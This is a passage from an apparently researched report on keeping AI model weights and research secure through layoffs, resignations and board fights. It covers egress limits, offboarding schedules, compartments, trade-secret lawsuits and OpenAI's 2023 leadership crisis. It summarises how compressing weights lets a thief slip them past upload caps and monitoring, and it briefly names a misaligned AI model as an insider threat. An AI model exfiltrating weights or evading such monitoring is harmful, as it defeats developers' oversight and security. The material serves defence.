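Executives often draw up a layoff list in secret, and may choose names by cost or by team without knowing who keeps the access logs running. The head of security should therefore check the list against the register before it becomes final. If someone in an essential job has to leave, their replacement should start before they go so that they can hand over the work. A company can tell that it missed an essential job when managers start phoning people they have just dismissed to ask how something works.

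Exempting people from a layoff doesn't stop them from resigning, as Twitter's three chiefs did. Retention pay may help, though some who stay will still be looking for other jobs. The company should plan to lose a few of the people it exempts, which is another reason to have deputies.

In 2025, OpenAI laid off some members of its insider-risk team, which works to stop model weights and other secrets from leaving the company, according to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, which cites a report by The Information. OpenAI confirmed the layoffs and said it needed to adapt to a wider set of threats as it grew. That could well be true, since a team recruited to watch a small research lab may lack the skills to protect a much larger company. Zafar doesn't link any theft to the layoffs. He also doesn't report how many people left or whether replacements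 had already started, which an outside assessor would need to know to tell an orderly replacement from a gap in protection.

### Fewer readers, then the cuts

In the earlier worked example, cutting the access list from 300 people to 30 removed nearly all the extra risk that turmoil had created. A cut that large is possible because most people who use a model only need to send it requests and get answers, which they can do through an interface without being able to read the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft of detailed requirements for RAND's highest security level, reserves direct access mainly for systems that train, run or fine-tune a model, or study its inner workings.

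The access list has to include software accounts and AI agents, whose permissions can continue long after the person who set them up has left. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned or compromised AI model as a separate kind of insider threat.

The company should shorten the list of people who can read the weights several weeks before it announces any layoffs, and decide by role who stays on it. Cutting the list the night before would reveal who was about to lose their job and give a thief on the list a reason to hurry. Closing leavers' accounts is a separate task, for the day each person goes. The usual sign of failure is a growing number of exceptions. A request like the one for Musk's executive assistant looks minor, and someone may lose their job for refusing it. A weekly count of everyone who can read the weights would show whether exceptions are building up, and if the count rises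 during a reorganisation, somebody senior should have to explain why.

Directors can make the reorganisation date depend on evidence that the earlier steps are complete. They might ask for a storage scan that finds no unexplained copies of the weights, a register that lists two current employees for every security measure, and written confirmation that the head of security has checked the layoff list. Twitter made its largest staff cut eight days after the takeover and 18 days before its new security programme was due, which left almost no time for such checks.

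A company that is running out of cash may have only a day to protect its weights. It should first block all new copies, lower the egress limit and shorten the access list, and leave the inventory and the register for later. These steps protect even the copies that nobody has found yet. They would also stop much of the company's research, so a company with a few weeks to prepare is better off following the full sequence.

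The company should check the register again after the reorganisation, because people who kept their jobs may have new duties or a new manager. Thiergart and colleagues call for reviewing a position's sensitivity whenever its duties change significantly. A large reorganisation could trigger hundreds of these reviews at once, so the staff who carry them out should also be exempt from the cuts.

### Protections that need less attention

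Some protections keep working for a while even if managers are distracted. A company has to build them before the trouble starts, and each still needs someone responsible for it.

Central storage means keeping the weights in very few places and doing all work on them there. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, the weights stay inside isolated networks called weight enclaves, each in a single building. Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run there. If researchers never have copies, a dismissed researcher's laptop can't contain one, and a forgotten account elsewhere in the company doesn't give access to the weights. This protection fails if people who find the enclave inconvenient keep working copies outside it.

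Two-person authorisation protects against a single dishonest or frightened employee. Thiergart and colleagues want software to enforce it, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that no one person holds all of it. They also require at least one of the two to be a custodian with the highest clearance. Their standard builds on the security catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency, which suggests rotating the duty among approvers so that two people have less opportunity to collude.

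Having more approvers makes it more likely that enough will remain after layoffs. If each approver has an even chance of leaving, the chance that fewer than two remain is 75% with two approvers, 31% with four and 3.5% with eight. Most approvers don't need to read the weights themselves, so a company can have eight and still keep the access list short. If the approvers hold parts of a key, the system should need only some of the parts, because otherwise a few resignations could lock the company out of its own model.

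The rule is weaker against pressure from above, because an executive who threatens to fire one employee for refusing access can also threaten a second. It still makes the order harder to carry out quietly. Before a dispute begins, the company should decide who may authorise a copy when leaders disagree.

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing closes much of this gap by running the model inside a sealed area of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read. The hardware can also prove to an outside party which program is running there, a process called attestation. Gekker and colleagues note that this technology can keep even a cloud provider's administrators from accessing what is being processed. An administrator's account left open after a layoff would then be much less dangerous. OpenAI,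 Anthropic and Google DeepMind have identified the technology as important for protecting advanced models.

Confidential computing is hard to put in place quickly. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth for importance, but it did not make their top ten for cost-effectiveness, which takes account of how hard a measure is to implement. It complicates loading a model, spreading it across several machines and monitoring it. The protection is also incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the machine's main processor for some of the protection, and that the makers of commercial chips don't claim their products resist physical attack. Current systems also can't stop someone from combining permitted operations in a way that leaks data.

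### How long a copy takes to leave

An egress limit slows theft. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, sending a terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. If the thief first compresses the file to a tenth of its size, sending it takes about 9 days.

| Compression before sending | One terabyte at 1 megabit per second | At 100 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 days | 926 days |
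| 10 times | 9 days | 93 days |
| 100 times | 22 hours | 9 days |

The delay is useful only if somebody notices the transfer. Suppose monitoring has a 5% chance each day of catching it. A thief then has less than a 1% chance of completing a 93-day transfer unnoticed, but a 62% chance of completing one that takes about 9 days. If layoffs in the security team reduce the daily chance of detection to 1%, the thief's chances rise to 39% and 91%. The limit works without anyone's attention, but at these speeds most of its value depends on staff monitoring for transfers.

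A low enough cap on outgoing data can protect the weights without any monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce a cap so low that theft would take too long even if nobody detected it. One way to set the cap is by how long the weights will stay valuable, which the earlier estimate put at up to nine months for an unreleased model. A one-terabyte model compressed tenfold would take nine months to steal at about 34 kilobits per second, or roughly 700 words of plain text a second. That rate might be enough for a research group but not for a popular product.

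Public services need far more capacity. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that sends ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million users, or about three terabytes a day in total. A cap that allowed this traffic would also allow a one-terabyte model to leave in about eight hours, unless the company inspected outgoing data to check that it looked like ordinary answers. Egress limits therefore work best for unreleased models that only staff use, which are also the models most worth stealing.

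For services that also produce images or speech, Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold the weights from those that send finished output to users. In their example, one image per user per day would multiply the outgoing data by about 50.

### What the compression study found

Compression could undermine an egress limit, so whoever is responsible for the limit needs to know how much a thief could compress the weights. Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, but those models have to work straight away. Brown and colleagues reasoned that a thief could accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with extra training.

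Their best result came from Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, a reduction of about fourteenfold, although they describe it as sixteenfold. After the repair training, the model scored 54.9% on a standard test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training.

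A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse. Compressing it roughly tenfold, to about 1.5 bits per parameter, cut its score on the same test from 70.5% to 48.5%, where guessing scores about 25%. At 3 bits per parameter, or about fivefold compression, it scored 65.5%. Brown and colleagues gave this model only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain the difference, but a thief with plenty of computing power could do more of it.

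The most alarming figure is a possible 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues based it on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked. They found signs that larger models compress more easily, but tested nothing close to the size of a frontier model. Tenfold compression seems a reasonable assumption for setting an egress limit, and a hundredfold is a possibility worth checking on the company's own models. A developer that stores its weights at 4 bits per parameter has already done some of this compression, so going from 4 bits to 1.15 makes the file only three and a half times smaller.

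Brown and colleagues also tested three defences:

- Training a model to resist compression made it 3% to 10% harder to compress. That would add less than a day to a nine-day transfer.
- Regularly rearranging the weights, without changing how the model behaves, is meant to stop a thief from fitting together pieces taken at different times. The researchers could undo this cheaply for a single layer of a model, while recovering a whole model proved much harder. It might slow a thief down, but a company shouldn't rely on it.
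- A forensic watermark hides a short code in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it without errors after further training. They did not test whether someone who knew about the watermark could remove it.

The watermark complements the inventory of copies, though it does not prevent theft. If every copy carries a different code and a stolen model turns up later, the company can tell which copy it came from and therefore who could read that copy at the time. This would be especially useful after a reorganisation, when the people who remember making the copy may have left. Brown and colleagues consider strict upload limits one of the simplest and most effective defences, so the study is a reason to lower the cap rather than abandon it.

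### What the SL5 standard adds, and what it costs

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026, turns SL5 from a goal into specific requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consulted senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, who may not all endorse every part. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on what takes longest to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips.

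Under the draft, the network for developing and running the most sensitive models is not connected to any outside network. Everyone who uses it works in shielded rooms without windows or wireless devices. The company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels and repeats background checks every 13 to 18 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be thorough enough to stop a leading state and think companies may need government help.

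Some of these requirements would be hard to keep up during staff cuts. Two people with the highest clearance must be present in the secure rooms at all times. Keeping one area open around the clock would take at least nine such people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or illness. If several resigned together, the company would have to close the area for part of the day or break the rule, and vetting replacements takes time. Budget cuts could also do lasting damage, because companies have to agree security features with chip makers while a chip is still being designed. A company that drops out of those talks to save money may have to wait for a later generation of chips to get those features.

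No company in the middle of a crisis could adopt the whole standard, but it could put a few parts in place more quickly, including two-person authorisation, a rule against extra copies and a cap on outgoing data from the servers that hold the most valuable weights.

High security slows research down, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Thiergart and colleagues describe the main restrictions. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, so an error that would normally take two minutes to fix requires another round of testing and signing. Transfers above the bandwidth limit require encrypted physical drives, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The task force lists this as an open problem. To reduce the burden, the draft allows faster experiments outside the enclaves, on the wider secure network, including experiments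 that AI models design and run themselves.

Each of these delays will hurt a company more when it has fewer researchers, and staff under pressure to ship the next model will want exceptions. The company can limit the delays by applying the strictest rules only to its best unreleased models.

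## Handling departures and the research people carry with them

A short access list and a low egress limit can keep the weights inside the company when people leave, but they do much less to protect algorithmic insights. The company can protect documents and code by revoking access at the right moment and checking what has already been taken out. Protecting what people remember depends mostly on having limited what each person learned.

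### When to close access

RAND's 2026 study (Brass-Gershovich et al.) gives one of the few outlines of offboarding written for AI developers. When someone leaves a company at the study's second-lowest security level, the company promptly removes their access to systems and buildings and recovers its devices. It also confirms that they have returned or deleted any data in personal accounts, and reminds them what they agreed to keep secret. The study doesn't set a deadline for any of this or specify how far back to check. The timings below are therefore inferred from how known thefts happened, and nobody seems to have tested them.

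| Departure | When to close access | What to do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation | Weights, source code and unreleased research on the day the person gives notice; email and handover documents on the last day | Keep logs on everyone, because the company gets no warning |
| Firing | Everything, as the meeting begins | Save the person's logs and a copy of their work files |
| Layoff | Weights, code and research for everyone at the same moment; email as each meeting begins | Review the logs of the people on the list |

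A company can close departing employees' access to its systems before their employment ends. If a contract or the law requires a notice period, the company can pay them through it while their access stays closed.

The right time to remove access is hardest to choose when someone resigns. If staff see colleagues locked out as soon as they give notice, a dishonest employee will copy files before giving notice, and an honest one may wait longer to say they are leaving, which shortens the handover. Thefts also cluster in an employee's final 30 days, and a two-week notice period covers only about half of that time. The company should still close access to the most valuable material when an employee gives notice, and do so for everyone so that it doesn't imply suspicion, but it also has to review the employee's activity in the weeks before.

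A person who leaves can still have access after their password is disabled, because they may be logged in on another device or hold keys that let a program into a system without a password. The company has to end those sessions, replace the keys, and either stop the leaver's scheduled jobs and AI agents or assign them to a new owner.

### How far back to look

Linwei Ding's theft from Google suggests that reviewing only the last two months of a departing employee's logs can miss nearly everything they took. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding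 his own company in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

According to the US Department of Justice, the indictment gives more exact dates for the uploads, 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The first upload came about 19 months before Ding resigned, and the last about seven months before. A review of his final two months would have covered only the download in December. That download moved files from his own account to his own computer, a transfer most employers would have no logs of.

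A reasonable compromise is to closely review the last two months of activity for everyone who leaves, and to run an automated search of the past two years for anyone who had access to the weights or the most valuable research. The search would look for bulk uploads to personal accounts, large downloads from outside the person's own project, and files renamed or converted before they left the network. This requires the company to keep two years of logs, and its lawyers should check that local privacy law allows it.

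Running the same search every week on current staff would be better still, since a review at departure might have found Ding's first upload a year and a half late. Prosecutors said Ding never told Google about his ties to the two Chinese companies, and that an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as if he was in the office while he was in China, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Comparing badge records with the country a laptop connects from might expose that trick.

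### Personal devices and the exit interview

An employer can take back its own laptop, but it normally needs consent or a court order to search a departing employee's personal phone or cloud storage. The dispute between xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and its former engineer Xuechen Li shows what can go wrong even with consent. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Li of breaking his confidentiality agreement. The company alleges that in mid-August 2025 Li admitted, in two meetings and a handwritten note, that he had taken its files, and that he handed over his devices on 18 August. It also alleges that he had changed the password to an important account a week earlier and failed to disclose others, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. No court seems to have ruled on whether these claims are true.

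A signed promise to let the company inspect an account is of little use if the password no longer works, so the company should ask the person leaving to log in during the exit interview with a reviewer present. The two should then delete any company files together. If the company suspects theft, it should save evidence before deleting anything.

Someone from security should run the interview with a person from human resources, and the leaver's own manager should stay out of it if the two have fallen out. It needs to cover:

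- which personal devices, email addresses and cloud accounts the person has used for work, even once
- where the only copies of their unfinished work are
- which keys, shared passwords and automated jobs they know about
- which projects remain secret, and for how long
- where they are going next, though they may decline to answer
- how to report a security or safety concern after leaving.

The conversation about secret projects deserves the most time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that many former employees may not realise that what they know is proprietary, so a general reminder about confidentiality won't help them. The interviewer should go through the person's projects and explain which parts are secret and which are already public. This should be done aloud or by project codename, because a leaver shouldn't take home a written list of the company's best ideas.

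### A 40-person layoff, hour by hour

Suppose a company lays off 40 people on one day, and six of them can read its model weights. The company has already shortened its access list and checked the layoff list against its control register. Twenty managers will hold individual meetings in two rounds.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Two weeks before | Security reviews the logs of the 40, starting with the six, and checks that enough approvers for two-person authorisation are staying |
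| 08:00 | IT runs the script that closes accounts on a test user |
| 08:30 | IT blocks new copies of the weights and lowers the egress limit for the whole company, so that the change doesn't single anyone out |
| 09:00 | The script closes access to weights, code and research documents for all 40. The first 20 meetings begin, including those with the six. Email, chat and badges stop working as each person's meeting starts |
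| 09:10 | Security confirms that none of the six accounts can open the weights, ends any open sessions and replaces every key the six knew |
| 09:20 | The remaining 20 meetings begin |
| 09:45 | Managers collect laptops. IT locks those of remote staff and sends couriers |
| 10:00 | The chief executive tells everyone else who has left and who now runs each security measure |
| 10:30 | Exit interviews begin, with the six first |
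| 13:00 | IT replaces the other shared passwords and finds new owners for scheduled jobs and AI agents |
| 15:00 | A second person compares the access lists with the 40 names |
| 17:00 | The head of security signs a list of anything unfinished, with a name and a deadline for each item, and restores normal copying and egress rules |

The script matters because closing accounts by hand is slow. If each person has 12 accounts and each takes five minutes, 40 people need 40 hours of work. Five administrators would finish at about 17:00, and someone near the end of the list would keep access for most of the day.

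All 40 people, not only the six, lose access to research at 09:00 because the egress limit protects weights much better than documents. News of the first meetings will reach the second group within minutes. If they still had access, each could copy files for up to 20 minutes, or 150 megabytes at 1 megabit per second. That is about 0.15% of a one-terabyte model compressed tenfold, but about 50,000 pages of plain text. Copying 2,000 pages, as many as Ding took, would take less than a minute without diagrams.

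The drawback is that 20 people lose access before anyone has spoken to them, and some will guess why. The company could avoid this with 40 managers, or reduce the wait by holding shorter meetings. It has a practical reason to treat these people with dignity, because they will remember its research for years and may soon be talking to its rivals.

The next morning, security repeats the 09:10 check in case an automated system has restored an account. For the next two months, it should watch for attempts to log in to closed accounts and ask remaining staff to report former colleagues who ask for internal details. IT should not wipe the returned laptops for reuse until the log review is complete. At 30 and 60 days, someone other than the person who did the work should confirm that every item on the list of unfinished tasks is closed.

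### Why former employees are an easy source

None of these steps removes what a person remembers. In the RAND study, experts judged which of 44 attack vectors were feasible for attackers at each level of operational capacity (OC). They considered attacks through former employees feasible even for amateurs (OC1).

That rating is plausible because the attacker doesn't have to break into anything and may need only a friendly conversation. But it measures whether an attack could work, not how often anyone tries it. The 20 participants were mostly security specialists, and the study lists AI research as the expertise of only one. They were well placed to judge how people steal secrets, but probably less able to judge how much a remedy would slow research.

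Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, screening during offboarding and a clear explanation of the consequences of sharing secrets. All three depend on the leaver's cooperation. Their main way to protect insights is compartmentalisation, which means letting each person see only the parts of the research their job requires. This limits what people know before they leave, and so what they can pass on.

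The study illustrates this with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who prepares training data and needs to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different kinds of data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of the part she needs. At level 3, each compartment has a codename and its own confidentiality agreement, and software logs the transfer of the summary. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden marker so that the company can trace a leak. By level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and the summary reaches her on a physical drive from a separate secure building.

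In the first case, Dr Chen could resign and take the entire recipe to a rival. From level 2 upwards, she could take only a description of how the recipe responds to data. Most of the benefit against an ordinary leaver therefore comes from the easiest version, which mainly requires managers to ask what a person needs to know. The higher levels mainly protect against people trying to get around the rules.

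### What compartments cost, and where they fail

Compartments make it harder for researchers to combine ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress. Researchers may repeat an experiment that another team has already tried, or wait for permission to ask a simple question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect noticeable constraints starting at level 3. At level 5, researchers couldn't work remotely on secret methods or travel freely, and the company might require them to live on site. The experts broadly agreed that strong measures are effective but expensive, and disagreed about whether the protection justifies the cost. Nobody seems to have measured how much these measures slow research.

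Compartments also protect less when many people leave at once. Suppose a company divides a training recipe into five parts and each researcher knows one, so a single leaver takes a fifth of it. Five leavers with randomly assigned parts would together know about 3.4 parts on average, but a rival that can choose whom to hire could get the whole recipe from five people who each know a different part. It may need only one hire if a research director oversees the whole recipe. Companies should therefore review senior leaders' access at least as carefully as engineers' access, even though staff may be reluctant to question a superior's permissions.

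The company can also lose its own research. If three people understand each compartment and each has a one in four chance of leaving, a given compartment has only a 1.6% chance of losing all three. With 20 such compartments, there is a 27% chance that at least one loses all three. If half the staff leave, as in Twitter's first layoffs, that chance rises to 93%. Each compartment therefore needs written records in a secure store, and someone outside the team who can authorise a successor to read them.

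OpenAI is the best-known developer to adopt this approach. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened security after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a competing model that January. Under a policy known as "information tenting", which OpenAI applied while developing its o1 model, only staff admitted to a project could discuss it in shared offices. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI kept some proprietary technology on offline computers, used fingerprint checks at the doors of some rooms, and blocked unapproved internet connections. The company had also strengthened security at data centres and hired more security staff. Some employees said the tenting policy had made it hard to do their work.

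Limiting a project to the people who need it is a RAND level 2 practice, while fingerprint checks and offline systems belong to level 4. A few level 4 measures don't put a company at level 4 overall. Tenting also depends on secure rooms, as the recorder in OpenAI's conference room showed.

### What trade-secret law can and cannot do

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. US federal law lets the owner sue anyone who wrongfully acquires, discloses or uses it. These lawsuits work best against departing employees who have taken files. xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025, and five days later Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). The order gave Li three business days to hand over his devices, accounts and passwords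 for an examination of up to 14 days. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that its files were gone.

A criminal investigation can slow this kind of recovery. Li's lawyer told the court that parts of the order might force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), and Judge Lin let Li object on that ground to handing over devices and answering questions. A company that wants its files back quickly should take legal advice on this before it calls the police, though it may have a duty to report the theft. No final ruling in the case against Li appears to be public.

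Suing the new employer is much harder. In a separate case, xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets by recruiting its staff, and pointed to eight former employees, according to the Daily Journal. Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged any wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, though she thought xAI might have claims against a couple of the former employees. One had allegedly sent source code to a personal device shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. At a hearing, the judge said that holding OpenAI responsible for this would come very close to liability for "mere possession", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*.

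xAI tried again with a new argument about Li's job interview. It said that OpenAI had asked him to present a past project, and that his slides revealed how xAI trained its Grok 4 model. In June 2026 the judge ended the case for good in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. She found that asking candidates about previous work is a routine part of hiring, and that xAI had not shown why OpenAI's interviewers should have recognised a trade secret. Even if they had, passively receiving one would not have been enough, because the law requires some active step to acquire it. OpenAI denied having or wanting xAI's secrets and said that Li never worked there, according to Konduparty (2026).

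The June order shows why a company should put its name on every sensitive document. xAI said that the first slide was marked "confidential material", but it did not allege that the label named xAI as the owner. The judge contrasted this with an earlier case in which the biotechnology company Genentech had put its own name on a confidential report. If a company has evidence that a leaver took files, its lawyers can also write to the new employer and identify the files, which makes it harder for that employer to argue later that it didn't know about them. Sending such a letter without evidence would be unfair to the leaver, who could lose the new job.

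If xAI's suit had continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts that this will be one of the hardest questions in such cases. A finished model doesn't reveal every technique used to build it, and a rival can say it found the same method independently.

The law also lets people take their general skills with them. An engineer who has learned to fix failing training runs may do the same for a competitor. Some courts have stopped people from taking a very similar job on the theory that they would inevitably disclose secrets, but California's courts reject that theory because it would amount to a ban on competing, as an article on Mondaq explains. The boundary between skill and secret is especially unclear when someone knows what doesn't work. A researcher who has watched an expensive method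 fail will avoid it in the next job without telling anyone why, and it is difficult to see how a court could prevent that.

Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, shows how unclear the facts in such disputes can be. In January 2026 its technology chief and at least two colleagues left for OpenAI, which announced their return the same day Murati announced the chief's departure. Wired reported a claim from a source close to the start-up that he had shared confidential information with competitors, but could not verify it. OpenAI told its staff that it did not share the start-up's concerns about him. No evidence for the claim seems to have become public. An orderly log review is useful in a dispute like this because the evidence it produces can clear a departing employee as well as incriminate one.

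Criminal law is slower and its results are less predictable. In August 2026 a judge threw out Ding's seven convictions for economic espionage because prosecutors hadn't proved that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. His seven convictions for theft of trade secrets remained. On 1 September he was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. The sentence came more than four years after the first upload. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The threat of prosecution may deter some people, but prosecution can't recover research that a rival has already used.

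### Paying people to stay, and stopping them from competing

Retention pay avoids many of these problems by keeping people at the company. It is most useful for the few who run essential security measures or understand an entire training recipe. Companies usually pay a bonus to anyone still employed on a certain date, but if everyone has the same date, many people may resign soon after it. Staggering the dates spreads these departures out. Money also won't keep someone who has lost confidence in the leadership, and a richer rival can offer more.

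Non-compete terms forbid people from joining a rival for some time after they leave. They are easier to check than confidentiality agreements, since a company can find out where someone works but not what they say in meetings. An unreleased model would give a thief a lead of up to nine months, according to the earlier estimate, so a researcher who waited six months before joining a rival would bring much staler knowledge. But California, where many leading AI developers are based, has a strong public policy against such terms.

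They also seriously harm people who have done nothing wrong. A specialist in training large models may have only a handful of possible employers, all of them competitors. Staff who can't leave have less power to object to how a company is run, which matters in a field where some have lost their jobs after raising safety concerns. The industry benefits when people move, because they bring useful methods with them, including methods for making models safer. A struggling company needs people to be able to move as much as any other company does, since it has to hire replacements.

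Paid gardening leave is a fairer compromise where the law allows it. The person stays on the payroll for a few months without access or duties, and can't start elsewhere until the period ends. Because the company pays for every month, it has a reason to keep the leave short and limit it to people whose knowledge is really valuable. If six researchers each cost $100,000 a month, three months of leave would cost $1.8 million. A company that won't pay that much to delay their move probably doesn't value the secrets enough to justify an unpaid ban. Banning people from competing is even harder to justify when the company has laid them off.

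## Settling who controls the weights in a leadership fight or takeover

Closing a leaver's accounts is simple only if everyone agrees who has left. In a leadership fight they may not agree, and control of the weights can change without anyone copying a file. OpenAI came close to such a change in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed to take him back within five days. No theft of weights or research from that week has come to light, but control of both could have changed lawfully within days.

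### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

*Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, is one of the fullest accounts of Altman's removal and draws on interviews with more than 25 people. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and departures earlier that year had shrunk it from nine members to six, so four votes were enough to decide who ran the company. On 16 November the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, voted Altman out on a 15-minute video call and told him the next day.

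| Date | Chief executive, according to the board | What could have moved control |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November | Mira Murati, the technology chief, as interim | Executives tell the board to resign that night or they will all leave |
| 18 November | Murati, who tells the board she can't continue | Microsoft suggests that Altman join it |
| 19 November | Emmett Shear, a founder of Twitch, from the evening | Microsoft says it is hiring Altman and invites other staff to follow |
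| 20 November | Shear | More than 700 of 770 staff have signed a letter saying they may go to Microsoft |
| 21 November | Shear | The board agrees to bring Altman back and to replace most of its own members |

The board held formal authority all week, but few people obeyed it. When Shear called a staff meeting on his first night, about a dozen came. Altman spent part of 19 November in OpenAI's office, expecting to get his job back. An engineer told to copy a model that day might have had to choose whether to follow the dismissed chief executive, who was in the building, the interim one, who wanted to step down, or a successor whom most colleagues ignored. No public report seems to cover whether OpenAI closed Altman's accounts or restricted copying.

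Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, could have ended up with most of what made the company valuable. By the morning after the dismissal, Microsoft had set up a subsidiary to take in OpenAI's staff and buy their equity stakes, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026). An OpenAI co-founder estimated that this would have cost about $25 billion. Researchers who change employers normally leave the weights behind, but Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023) that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights to keep serving existing products and developing the technology.

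Nadella gave a more modest account in May 2026 as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. He testified that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company (Waters, 2026, *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*). He also said that his confident remarks in 2023 were meant to reassure customers, according to The American Bazaar. Both accounts could be accurate, because Microsoft would hardly have needed control of OpenAI if it had rights to the models and employed the people who knew how to improve them. But this description of Microsoft's 2023 rights relies on Nadella, who had reason to emphasize the company's strength that week in 2023 and to play it down in court.

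That weekend the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival developer. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that the proposal would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI, and that he joined a call about it with Anthropic's leaders (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He opposed the idea but remembered the other directors as more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. He didn't know which company had approached the other first.

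Toner publicly disputed his recollection, according to The New Guard's *Closing Arguments*. However, Lopatto (2026) reports from the trial that the board had discussed both a merger and making Anthropic's Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, and that Toner called this an option worth considering. So there is good evidence that the discussion took place, but it is unclear who started it or how serious it was. A merger would probably have taken months, and regulators might have blocked it. Amodei could have started as chief executive almost at once, as Shear did, and the head of a rival company would then have been giving orders about OpenAI's weights.

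In the end, control of OpenAI changed through board seats. D'Angelo stayed, two new directors joined, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat. The deal gave Microsoft a non-voting board observer. Nadella had objected to two possible directors because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and one person he suggested later joined the board, according to GeekWire. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his advice. Musk alleges that Microsoft helped engineer a "coup" and seize the board, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*.

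Sutskever called the process leading to the dismissal "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected staff to feel strongly either way. The directors had kept their plan secret because they feared that Altman would rally his supporters if he found out. A board in that position can't ask the security team to prepare for a dismissal, so a standing procedure that isn't aimed at any particular person must already be in place.

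### What Microsoft may use now

The two companies have changed their contract several times since then. Under the terms it announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI able to outperform humans (Microsoft, 2025). Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI.

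The contract doesn't count most weights as research, so Microsoft keeps its longer-lasting rights to them. But according to OpenAI, models intended only for internal use do count as research. A model that staff use for months before its release could arguably be classified either way, and the public summary doesn't settle the question.

In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. OpenAI may now serve its products through any cloud provider. The announcement doesn't mention research methods, so it is unclear whether the earlier October terms for them still apply. According to Willison (2026), the companies had said as recently as February that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. The April agreement still governed the partnership in October 2026,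 when Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reported that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24%.

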